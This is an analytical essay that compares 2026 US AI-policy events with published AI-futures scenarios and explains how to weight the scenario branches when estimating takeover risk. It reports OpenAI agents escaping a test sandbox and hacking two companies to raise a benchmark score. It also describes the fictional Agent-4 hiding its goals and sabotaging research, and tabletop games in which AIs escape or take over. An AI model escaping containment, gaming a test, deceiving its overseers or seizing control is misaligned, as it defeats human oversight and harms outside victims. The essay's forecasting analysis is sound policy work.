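In 2026, officials had much earlier warning about codebreaking. VandeHei reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that from the summer on, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that they were progressing unexpectedly fast in the mathematics behind encryption. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could if they used enough compute.

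Officials could also check some of what companies told them. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The real government is therefore better placed than the one in *AI 2027*, where the president can only ask OpenBrain whether its AIs are loyal. But the NSA's expertise is in codes and hacking, and it may have no way to tell whether a model is hiding its goals.

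The most serious misbehavior that became public in July was easy to see because it had outside victims who could complain. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Agent-4 sabotages research inside OpenBrain, so its misbehavior has no outside victim.

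Congress knew much less than the executive branch, as *AI 2027* assumes. In August, five Democratic senators had to ask the administration which agencies and officials judge whether a model is dangerous, and by what standards (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). One signer, Mark Warner, is the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees the NSA.

### What the Defense Production Act permits

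The emergency power in these scenarios is nearly always the Defense Production Act. With a priority order under Title I, the Pentagon could probably get access to a commercial AI model ahead of private customers. Rozenshtein considers it unsettled whether an order could also make the company build a version without its usual restrictions.

The allocation power goes further, letting the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as the president thinks necessary for national defense. A datacenter is a facility and computing time is a service, so on a plain reading the president could decide who uses a company's compute. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, however, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without causing appreciable hardship.

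The penalty for willful disobedience is a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to matter to an AI company, but the prison term might deter its chief executive. If a company breaks a contract with a customer in order to comply, the Act bars the customer from collecting damages.

The Act no longer lets the president take the datacenters themselves, because Congress let its title on requisitioning property lapse in 1953. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. His lawyers did not rely on the Act's seizure provisions, which they called too cumbersome for the crisis. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks after the seizure, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Courts can therefore move quickly in an emergency, although the American lead over China in *AI 2027* is also about eight weeks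 when the committee votes.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the government forces OpenBrain's rivals to sell it computing power. An allocation order might make them rent it computing time, if courts accepted that national defense required it. A forced sale would be much harder to defend, especially for token payments, because the Constitution requires just compensation, so the story legally depends on the rivals' consent.

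To slow AI development, the president could try to use the allocation power indirectly, for instance by reserving all large clusters for running existing models, which would leave none for training even without an order banning it. A court might object that a law for increasing defense production cannot be used to stop it, and no president has tested the point on this scale.

A lesser-known part of Title VII, which no president in the scenarios tries, may suit a slowdown better. It lets the government bring competing companies into a voluntary agreement for national defense, and gives those who follow it a defense against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. AI companies that wanted to pause together might ask for the same protection, but the provision was written for shortages, and they would have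 to persuade the government that a pause helps national defense.

In 2023 President Biden used the Act's information powers to order companies to report their largest training runs. Trump rescinded that order soon after returning to office.

### Control by other means

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a test of the contract route. OpenBrain accepts each new contract term because it wants the president's favor, but Anthropic refused to give way over the possible use of its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) recounts the dispute.

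The Pentagon may have considered the Defense Production Act first. mr-branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that 573 Google and 93 OpenAI employees said so in a letter. Their account is weak evidence of what the Pentagon discussed, since they work for other companies. But the choice between the Act and the label matters for the forecasts, because an order under the Act would have tied Anthropic to the government, while the label pushed it away.

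The contract route therefore led to a rupture, which no main scenario anticipates. The rupture also fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's forecast of a gradual merger, since a government that meant to gather the best AI companies into one project would have little reason to expel one of them. The worry behind the label fits his argument better, though. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the Pentagon considered authorized. In *AI 2027*, the oversight committee eventually controls the document that specifies how the models behave, which would settle this kind of dispute.

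In August a California judge found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different rule, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called that a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The dispute had by then lasted seven months, so *AI 2027* is right that litigation is slow compared with its AI projects, which gain or lose their leads within two or three months.

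The closest event to a scenario's shutdown order came on June 12, when the Commerce Department cited an undisclosed national security concern and told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Officials later described the concern as a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the order on June 30. On June 26 OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

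The June order makes the shutdown in the 2026 variant of *AI 2027* more believable. In that scenario, the president orders OpenBrain to stop running Agent-4 because it is probably misaligned. The real government acted faster, over something much less frightening. But its order concerned who could use a model and lasted 18 days, so it does not show that the same officials would give up a model indefinitely because its goals might be wrong.

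In *AI 2027*, the United States uses export controls on chips to hold China back. The department instead used export law to take an American company's product off the domestic market. The senators called this an "infrequently used authority" and asked how restricting foreigners inside the United States was consistent with existing law.

Executive Order 14409 set up a formally voluntary framework for companies to submit new models for government review before release. But a company that saw Anthropic's models disappear within hours has good reason to accept an unofficial request. The senators seem to have suspected this, since they asked for the legal basis for model changes that officials had requested while raising the possibility of export controls. VandeHei compares the NSA's role to a "secret regulatory regime".

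Informal approval of releases fits the gradual tightening that *Soft Nationalization* predicted. But officials have not taken seats on company boards, and the administration has loosened controls as well as tightened them. The essay also predicted official approval before large training runs, while the known interventions mostly concern finished models and one field of research. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's estimate for a government-led project remains open because it runs to 2035.

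### Fear of China and evidence about safety

Trump's recent remarks resemble the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why the United States should stop when it is winning. On September 29, Trump explained why he did not want to cooperate too much with China: "Why would I want to do anything?" The United States was leading, he said, and there would be no "second place." NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) also reports his promise never to stifle the technology.

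Several scenario writers reason that a longer lead makes it easier to slow down. But Trump cited the lead as a reason against a slowdown, and his allies oppose one on the grounds that the lead is under threat. In September, for example, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium by warning about China (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). If officials treat both a large lead and a small one as reasons to race, the size of the lead will be less useful for predicting their decision than these writers suppose.

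In *AI 2027*, the White House responds to the discovery of Chinese theft by adding guards and continuing. The NSA's behavior is a counterexample. The administration asked the companies to pause their work on the mathematics of encryption, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. The difference may be that officials could see what a thief would gain from this research, while it is harder to picture a general advance in AI as a stolen weapon.

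The request covered only one field, and the companies may not have agreed to it. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them paused. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat.

China also matters as a supplier, which the scenarios mostly miss. Chinese companies publish capable models that anyone can download. The senators complained that sudden American restrictions encourage customers to switch to these models, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order. When OpenAI's agents hacked one of the companies in July, the victim used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help. A US government that slows its own companies may therefore lose customers to China long before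 it loses the lead in research. A rule that only slowed the training of new models would drive away fewer customers at first than restrictions on public use.

### Whether public alarm moves policy

In *AI 2027*, the White House creates a powerful Oversight Committee within weeks of the leak. In 2026, a White House accord with AI companies came almost as fast but carried much less power. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Seventeen days later, Trump and the companies signed the accord, in which the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people might oversee the whole enterprise,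 the same number as on the *AI 2027* committee.

On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the force's other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. The force reports to Trump and the chief of staff, and its stated task is to keep America ahead and protect Americans' interests. The announcement did not give it a vote on whether a company may use a model, the one power that makes the fictional committee important.

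Congress did less, although members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar then introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), a hostile account, describes the bill as comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. None of these bills had become law by the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's call, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

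ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the calls for limits as a "conspiracy" and that Johnson largely deferred to the White House. It also notes that both parties acted quickly in the pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis. Warner said Congress never does anything until it has a "holy heck moment". The July hacking was apparently not such a moment, since its victims were technology companies and it did not interrupt most voters' lives.

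Johnson scheduled a House vote in September on who pays for the power that datacenters use, according to Saunders, while a bill giving the companies the antitrust protection they wanted was still pending. Opposition to datacenters is local and bipartisan, and people can connect it to their electricity bills. Scenario writers usually treat public anger about jobs, prices and misalignment as one pressure that leads to control of AI, but politicians can respond to the anger about prices without addressing the rest.

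The Axios reporter Madison Mills published something close to the leak in *AI 2027* about eleven months early. VandeHei and Allen recount that, just before Thanksgiving, Mills reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think their strongest in-house models are now too dangerous to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. No committee followed. But the fictional memo describes experiments on one model, whereas Mills reported employees' general opinions, which are easier to ignore.

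The midterm elections may have a slower effect. Members of the new Congress have shown an appetite for strict AI rules, Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, but any bill would have to survive a presidential veto, which takes two thirds of both chambers to override. *AI 2040* gives voters until the 2028 presidential election to change the policy, and the evidence of 2026 suggests this is more realistic than a change after a few weeks of outrage. It is also much slower than AI research. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares policymaking to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

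### Whether rivals can agree to slow down

American companies found it easy to agree on regulation in principle. By July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a regulation plan. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, though they differed on Washington's role. Agreeing to bear the burden of regulation is harder, and the companies' position resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

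Suppose two companies each value a careful race, where both slow down, at 8 and a dangerous race, where neither does, at 5. If only one slows down, it gets 2 and the other gets 10. Each company then does better by racing whatever its rival does (10 against 8, or 5 against 2), so both race and get 5, although both would prefer 8. With a penalty of 4 for racing, each does better by slowing down whatever its rival does (8 against 6, or 2 against 1), so both slow down. This is why a company can sincerely ask for a law that binds it and still refuse to slow much alone. In Amodei's words, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

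That sentence comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published on November 30. It proposes risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block training or releases. It also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. The wait addresses the main danger in *AI 2027*, which comes from Agent-4's work inside OpenBrain before any release.

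A 90-day wait would set the company back by less than the two-month American lead that Metaculus users expected, because the company could go on working with its older model. Suppose the old model doubles the pace of algorithmic research and the new one would triple it. In 90 days the company makes the progress that humans alone would make in 180 days, instead of 270. With the new model, it then needs 30 days to make up the difference. If the old model speeds research up 10 times and the new one 25 times, the same wait sets the company back 54 days. The rule therefore causes a longer setback as AI takes over more of the research, which is when it would matter most.

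On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed humans, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. Plan A in *AI 2040* has a similar ceiling, which the United States and China raise together. No one yet has the role of setting or enforcing the thresholds in OpenAI's version.

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that big companies with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but that these costs are too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. Lawmakers could address this by applying the rules only above a certain amount of training compute. Safety advocates would object if the threshold were too high, because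 a small model that anyone can download and modify may also be dangerous. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

Sacks had answered Amodei's September call more bluntly, telling the companies to slow down without waiting for anyone's permission. They have slowed down a little. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House accord, NPR reports, and Altman said that pacing its progress sometimes means not training a model.

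In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders want to keep using Agent-4 despite their researchers' warnings. OpenAI behaved better than its fictional counterpart, but its decision was also easier. OpenAI stood to lose revenue by withholding a product, while OpenBrain would lose the model that does most of its research.

Agreements between governments have gone less far. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel could help in a crisis like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency game, where players needed to know quickly whether China was behind an attack, but it does not limit what either country develops.

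VandeHei and Allen report that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact built on the principle that humans must always control AI, and that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has endorsed the idea. But Plan A depends on counting chips and inspecting datacenters, which a principle of human control does not require. Both sides in *AI 2027* could sign such a pact and continue as before, since each believes it controls its own AI.

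In most scenarios, middle powers like Britain can do little until the great powers have decided. Those scenarios would gain support if Burnham's pact came to nothing. If it led to inspections, that would count against both the race ending and the assumption in *AI 2040* that a serious deal must wait for a new American president.

### Predictions with dates

| Prediction | Due | State in early December 2026 |
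|---|---|---|
| Officials grow frightened and consider an AGI Manhattan Project (*Situational Awareness*) | 2026–2027 | Partly met. The NSA was alarmed, but Trump rejects limits and has announced no merged project. |
| Government AGI project (*Situational Awareness*) | 2027–2028 | Not yet due |
| China begins to nationalize AI research (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2026 | Apparently missed. Investors still traded shares in at least one leading Chinese lab in June. |
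| Pentagon hires the leading AI company, which cooperates (*AI 2027*) | Late 2026 | Missed in Anthropic's case |
| Officials join a committee with power over the leading company's best model (*AI 2027*) | October 2027 | Not yet due |
| White House restricts freely downloadable models (Big AI) | Early 2027 | Not yet due. The June order hit models that Anthropic keeps on its own servers. |
| An AI escapes, and the president asks companies to pause releases (Diplomacy) | Late 2027 | The escape came in July 2026. The public response was a voluntary accord. |
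| AI is the biggest issue in a presidential election (*AI 2040*) | 2028 | Not yet due |

The scenarios were more accurate about alarming events than about the responses to them. An AI escaped more than a year earlier than the Centre for Future Generations had forecast, and the US president then promised not to limit development. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters, because the dates for the largest responses they predict haven't arrived yet. Predictions about China's response were also wrong, so American politics alone doesn't explain the errors.

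Events can also match a forecast in name only. A generous grader could count the "Super Intelligence Force" as the committee in *AI 2027*, formed a year early. The test should be what the officials can stop, and by that standard the Commerce Department's 18-day order was a stronger intervention than the task force.

### Companies that ask to be slowed down

The largest surprise is that the companies asked for limits and the president refused. In *AI 2027*, weaker companies lobby for rules against OpenBrain while OpenBrain wins the president over. In *AI 2040*'s Plan C, the leading company pauses only reluctantly. None of the main scenarios has the leading companies asking for limits on themselves.

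In July, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other labs, including senior executives, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This request resembles Barnett and Scher's off switch, since a government could build the tools without deciding to use them. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI then supported the letter as a company and said the world may need to pace AI once development accelerates enough. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain removes people who sympathize with AI safety, and its employees use their influence to protect their chief executive.

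Sacks's suspicion about motives deserves some weight, because the companies would help write the rules, and an audit that OpenAI can easily afford might ruin a startup. But the companies have also slowed their own work without a rule requiring it. Altman said the July hacking forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and Anthropic's six-week delay gave its rivals time. These setbacks are small for companies of their size, so the companies could have accepted them out of sincere fear or to help win favorable regulation. Support for a compute ceiling low enough to stop a company's own next model would be much better evidence of sincerity.

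This adds a branch to the scenarios in which companies want to slow down and Washington does not. The companies could try to coordinate by themselves, but antitrust law would obstruct this unless Congress passes the pending bill or the administration uses the voluntary-agreement provision. Each company could also slow down alone for a few weeks at a time, as they are doing now. Or the first company to fear falling behind could end the arrangement, and the others would resume racing too.

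## How branch weights are set and defended

Good branch weights leave some probability for futures that no published scenario describes. Dividing 100% among the published endings, for example, would have left none for a future in which companies ask for limits and a president refuses them. The weights also need justification, because any estimate of the total danger depends on them.

### Adding up the risk

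Once a forecaster has given every branch a weight, the total risk is a sum. Multiply each branch's weight by the risk of disaster within that branch, then add the results:

total risk = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each w is the weight of one branch, each r is the risk within it, and the weights add up to 100%. Suppose the race branch has a weight of 70% and a 60% risk of AI takeover, while the slowdown branch has a weight of 30% and a 20% risk. The race contributes 42 percentage points and the slowdown 6, so the total risk is 48%.

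Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted the possible responses to misaligned AI into five levels of political will:

- **Plan A:** Governments cooperate internationally and gain about ten years for safety work, with a slow and controlled transition to very powerful AI.
- **Plan B:** The US government secures a lead of one to three years and spends it on safety.
- **Plan C:** The leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on misalignment, then hands the research over to AIs quickly and perhaps clumsily.
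- **Plan D:** The company's leaders give little support. A small internal team with limited compute tries to get safety research out of the AIs and prepare a plausibly safe handover.
- **Plan E:** Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the most useful work is to increase political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Moving ten percentage points of weight from E to A cuts the total risk by 0.10 × (75% − 7%), or 6.8 percentage points. For any two branches, the change in total risk is the weight moved times the difference between their risks.

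Greenblatt nevertheless recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, and stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. This can make sense under the formula, because total risk also falls when people make a likely branch less dangerous. If a year of campaigning moved one point of weight from Plan E to Plan A, total risk would fall by 0.68 points. Hamamoto reports that Greenblatt later gave the *AI 2040* version of Plan D a 28% chance. If researchers inside the companies cut the risk in a branch of that weight by three points, total risk would fall by 0.84 points.

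The figure of 6.8 points is probably too high. Governments that chose Plan A without much persuasion would probably have seen alarming evidence and had officials who understood it. Governments that campaigners only just persuaded to adopt it might inspect less carefully and give up sooner. Part of the gap between 7% and 75% comes from the kind of government that adopts each plan, and moving weight from one plan to the other would not change that part.

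### The odds behind AI 2040

Five of *AI 2040*'s six authors have estimated how likely each of its plans is to happen. The table combines their ranges, as Hamamoto reports them, with the takeover risks implied by Lifland's estimates. The weights in the fourth column are illustrative. They lie near the middle of each range and leave 10% for everything else, including Plan S.

| Plan | Five authors' odds that it happens | Takeover risk (Lifland) | Illustrative weight | Points of total risk |
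|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified deal with China | 3–15% | 28% | 9% | 2.5 |
| B: sabotage of China's program | 8–15% | 50% | 12% | 6.0 |
| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 55% | 16% | 8.8 |
| C: leading company slows down | 10–20% | 60% | 15% | 9.0 |
| D: race | 25–50% | 75% | 38% | 28.5 |
| Other | No estimate | No estimate | 10% | 0–10 |

The five named plans contribute about 55 percentage points of risk. The rest could add between 0 and 10 points, depending on whether it is mostly shutdowns or races with no safety work. The total risk is therefore between about 55% and 65%, and about half of it comes from Plan D. All five authors consider Plan D the most likely. Larsen gives it 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean 30%, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%.

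Their disagreements about politics affect the total risk less than their disagreements about alignment. If Plan A's weight rises from 3% to 15% and all of the increase comes from Plan D, the total risk falls by 5.6 points. But Greenblatt puts the takeover risk under Plan D at 45% and Kokotajlo puts it at 90%, and with a weight of 38% that difference changes the total by 17 points. Under Plan C, the estimates range from about 20% for Greenblatt to about 70% for Larsen and Kokotajlo.

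The result also depends on which disasters the forecaster counts. Lifland gives a great future a 42% chance under Plan A, 25% under both B and C+, 20% under C and 10% under D. With the weights in the table, these average about 18%. Plan B has a takeover risk five points lower than C+ but the same chance of a great future. Under every plan, humans could keep control of AI and still end up with a war or a dictator.

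The published odds for Plan A differ slightly. Hamamoto and Friedman both give 3% to 15%, while *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it". The looser wording probably explains the higher range. Kokotajlo said in that interview that a major deal with China, a significant slowdown of the companies and total research transparency all seem unlikely, and that transparency is probably the least likely. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a deal, an 80% chance that a deal would seriously slow the companies down, and a 40% chance of full transparency if both happen. Plan A then has an 8% chance. Including similar deals with ordinary audits instead of full transparency would raise the total to 20%.

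Estimates of the danger under Plan A vary more. Greenblatt gave 7% in 2025, Kokotajlo gives about 15% for total catastrophe, and the *AI 2040* authors' individual estimates imply a takeover risk of 19% to 30%. The definitions of both the plan and the disaster changed between estimates. Because Plan A's weight is small, the choice of estimate hardly affects the total. At a weight of 9%, Plan A contributes 0.6 percentage points if its risk is 7% and 2.7 if it is 30%.

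### Why two endings do not mean even odds

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time with no particular ending in mind, then scrapped the result and did it again. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story followed their best guess "at each moment" about what would most likely happen next. That method produced the race ending. For the slowdown ending, they instead asked how humans would most likely keep control.

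The answer to that question isn't a probability for the slowdown. For example, of 100 possible futures that reach the committee's vote in October 2027, humans might lose control in 70 and keep it in 30. Of those 30, 12 might follow something like the slowdown ending, 10 might involve an early treaty and 8 might go some other way. The slowdown ending would then be the most likely way for humans to keep control, but its weight would be only 12%.

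The two endings of *AI 2027* look equally likely because they are similar in length and the committee votes are 6–4 in each direction. Readers who divide their belief evenly among the options presented would give each ending 50%. The same method would give each of the five plans in *AI 2040* 20%, which is more than any of its authors gives Plan A and less than any of them gives Plan D.

The race ending can be the most plausible story without being more likely than not. The year in the title is a similar case. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI when they published, but their medians were later. Hamamoto reports 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 to 2035 for the other authors. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 25% chance, 2028 a 20% chance and 2029 a 15% chance, and spreads the remaining 40% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance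 that AGI comes later is 75%.

### Judgment and base rates

Most branch weights are educated guesses. Kokotajlo said that after talking to many people he doubts anyone knows what will be politically feasible. In his view, people in Washington are very good at sensing what is feasible now but bad at predicting what will be feasible in a few years, once AI has transformed the situation. Politicians often do the opposite of what they promised two years earlier.

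Debate does not necessarily make such guesses converge. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute tournament between subject experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction. The two groups had incentives to persuade each other and exchanged thousands of forecasts over several months, but the experts' estimates of AI risk were still much higher at the end. Although the tournament was mainly about the size of the risk, its result suggests that disagreements like the one between Greenblatt and Kokotajlo over Plan D will not disappear soon.

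A base rate is how often something similar has happened before. It gives a forecaster a starting point that does not rely on intuitions about AI, but it depends on which cases count as similar. If Plan A is like the START agreements on nuclear weapons, which failed after about 30 years, the chance of failure is about 3% a year, and the deal has a 74% chance of lasting ten years. If Plan A is more like the nuclear deal with Iran, the chance of failure is about 50% a year, and the deal will almost certainly not last ten years.

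Friedman cites an estimate from *AI 2040* of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year. That rate is closer to START's than to the Iran deal's. The estimate describes risk within the Plan A branch, not the branch's weight. Lifland's 28% takeover risk for Plan A should already include the cases where the deal collapses, so a forecaster who also lowered Plan A's weight for that reason would count the same risk twice.

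Base rates are less useful for the weight of a treaty branch, which depends on how often governments sign such treaties. Historians can list the arms control treaties that governments signed, but there is no similar list of the ones they considered and dropped. Nationalization has the same problem. Truman's seizure of the steel mills is easy to find, but the strikes in which presidents considered a seizure and decided against it are harder to count.

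### Games and forecasting questions

Kokotajlo gives a rough count of outcomes from about 100 tabletop exercises run by the AI Futures Project, most of which start a few months before AI automates AI research. Players usually race. The public is angry but seldom achieves much, and by the end the AIs could easily take over if they were misaligned. In about four games, an AI escaped and the governments agreed to shut down AI progress and rebuild it slowly, while the United States, China, or both kept a small secret project running.

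These games aren't a random sample of real futures. If they were, four out of 100 would suggest a true rate of about 1% to 10%, but bias from the choice of players and rules could easily be larger than that margin. The count is also a minimum for late shutdowns, since Kokotajlo mentions many games in which presidents suddenly reversed course after an incident, usually too late.

About ten other games began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. The organizers assumed the step that Plan A's weight is supposed to measure, so these games are evidence only about the risk within the branch. Outcomes were much better on average, but roughly two of the games went wrong in a similar way. Governments restricted compute without requiring open research, alignment made little progress, and a new administration then let the companies race to superintelligence, which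 took over. Two failures in ten games fit the authors' risk estimates of 19% to 30%, but also fit a true rate anywhere from 3% to 55%.

Forecasting questions with deadlines are easier to check than judgment or games. Metaculus users put the chance of government control of AI companies at 23%, while Anderson-Samways and Delaney's forecasters and experts put it at 34%. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because control of any company, however small, could count in the Metaculus question, while Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked only about the first project to reach a high level of AI.

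Neither question matches Plan B, which begins in 2029 and includes sabotage of China. *AI 2040* gives Plan B odds of 8% to 15%, lower than both figures, which is sensible for a plan that needs both a takeover and a campaign of sabotage. Its odds for Plan A also serve as a forecast for a treaty that restricts advanced AI. The authors want that treaty and had an incentive to make it look achievable, so their low estimate is more credible than a high one would have been.

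Forecasts also differ in how many people contributed to them. The workshop that produced the Metaculus and FLI forecasts had about 20 participants, but only five or six answered the average question. The organizers published the medians and warned that these had "low to moderate resilience", meaning a little new information could change them. With five forecasters, the median is a single person's answer. Questions of this kind also suit branch weights better than the risks within branches, because no one could score a forecast of human extinction if it came true.

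### Detail makes a story less likely

If each step in a four-step story has a 60% chance, given the steps before it, the whole story has a 13% chance of happening exactly as written (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Every other combination of outcomes is even less likely if each step has only one alternative. There is a 35% chance that exactly one step goes differently and a 35% chance that exactly two do. The most likely story will therefore probably be wrong at one or two steps, and an error about the government's decision would put readers in a different branch.

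In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said it is still valuable to work through specific hypotheses in detail, even unlikely ones. Mowshowitz adds that unlikely things do happen, so a scenario without any would be even less likely. This is a good reason to include a surprise in a scenario, but it does not justify the weight given to the whole scenario.

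The solution is to give weights to broad categories and treat each story as one example of a category. Lifland's definition of Plan D covers any race at nearly full speed in which companies spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. Thousands of stories meet that description, so the plan can have a weight of 50%. The race ending of *AI 2027*, with all its details, such as special economic zones and a 2029 treaty, is only one of those stories and must have a far smaller probability.

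*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* argues for developing the first few forks before adding detail to any single path, because the earliest branches contain the most probability. It notes that Barnett and Scher's preferred path, an international halt, seems to depend on the fewest conditions. Counting conditions is a useful first check, but it can mislead because some conditions are much harder to meet than others. A plan that needs four steps with a 60% chance each has about a 13% chance of working, which is better than a plan that needs one step with a 10% chance. If persuading governments to halt is that hard, a halt could be less likely to work than a plan with more conditions.

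In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) calls for a large set of competing scenarios, some that predict and some that recommend. Such a set would help forecasters find the branch points, but they would still have to avoid giving a future more weight just because more scenarios describe it.

### Weights change with the timetable

Lifland's comparison assumes the US government attempts each plan from early 2029. Kokotajlo thinks there is about an even chance that automated AI research will arrive before then, under a different president.

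Suppose two forecasters both give Plan A a 15% chance if automated research comes after 2028 and a 3% chance if it comes sooner. The one who shares Kokotajlo's timetable gives Plan A 9% overall, while the other, who sees only a 20% chance of early automation, gives it 12.6%. The difference comes entirely from their views on the speed of research, since they agree on how likely Washington and Beijing are to sign a deal under either timetable.

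Forecasters can keep correcting their estimates of how fast AI is advancing. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that the pace was about 70% to 90% of that in *AI 2027*, according to Hamamoto. There is no similar measure for political reactions, so forecasters revise those weights after individual events. Less than four weeks after the group published *AI 2040*, Lawfare said in its introduction of Kokotajlo that the estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A had already changed. Kokotajlo said the AI employees' letter asking for tools to slow development was very encouraging.

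Kokotajlo also said in July that AI governance was going better than expected a year or two earlier, because the Trump administration had been more willing to "bring the foot down on the companies". A forecaster can calculate how much an event like the June order against Anthropic should change an estimate of that willingness. Suppose that, before the order, someone thought there was a 30% chance that the government was willing to overrule AI companies, and that such an order was three times as likely from a willing government as from an unwilling one. Multiplying the odds of 30 to 70 by three gives 90 to 70, or a 56% chance.

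The June order is weaker evidence of which branch comes next, because a government willing to act could take over the companies, regulate them or negotiate with China, and the order fits all three. It should lower the weight of futures in which Washington stands aside and raise the others by a similar proportion. Trump's later dismissal of calls for limits counts against regulation and a deal with China, but not against a takeover.

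### Forecasts that officials read

A forecast of how a government will react to rising AI capability may change that reaction. Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped that *AI 2027* would start a broad conversation about how to steer toward better futures. If its race ending frightens officials into acting, publishing the scenario will have made that ending less likely.

A forecaster who knew how much publishing a forecast changes the outcome could allow for it. Suppose a race has a 70% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and every ten points of published probability lower the real chance by two points. A published forecast of 70% would be wrong, because publication lowers the chance to 56%. A forecast of about 58% would stay accurate after publication, since 70 − 0.2 × 58.3 ≈ 58.3. In practice, nobody knows how strongly officials respond, or whether they respond at all.

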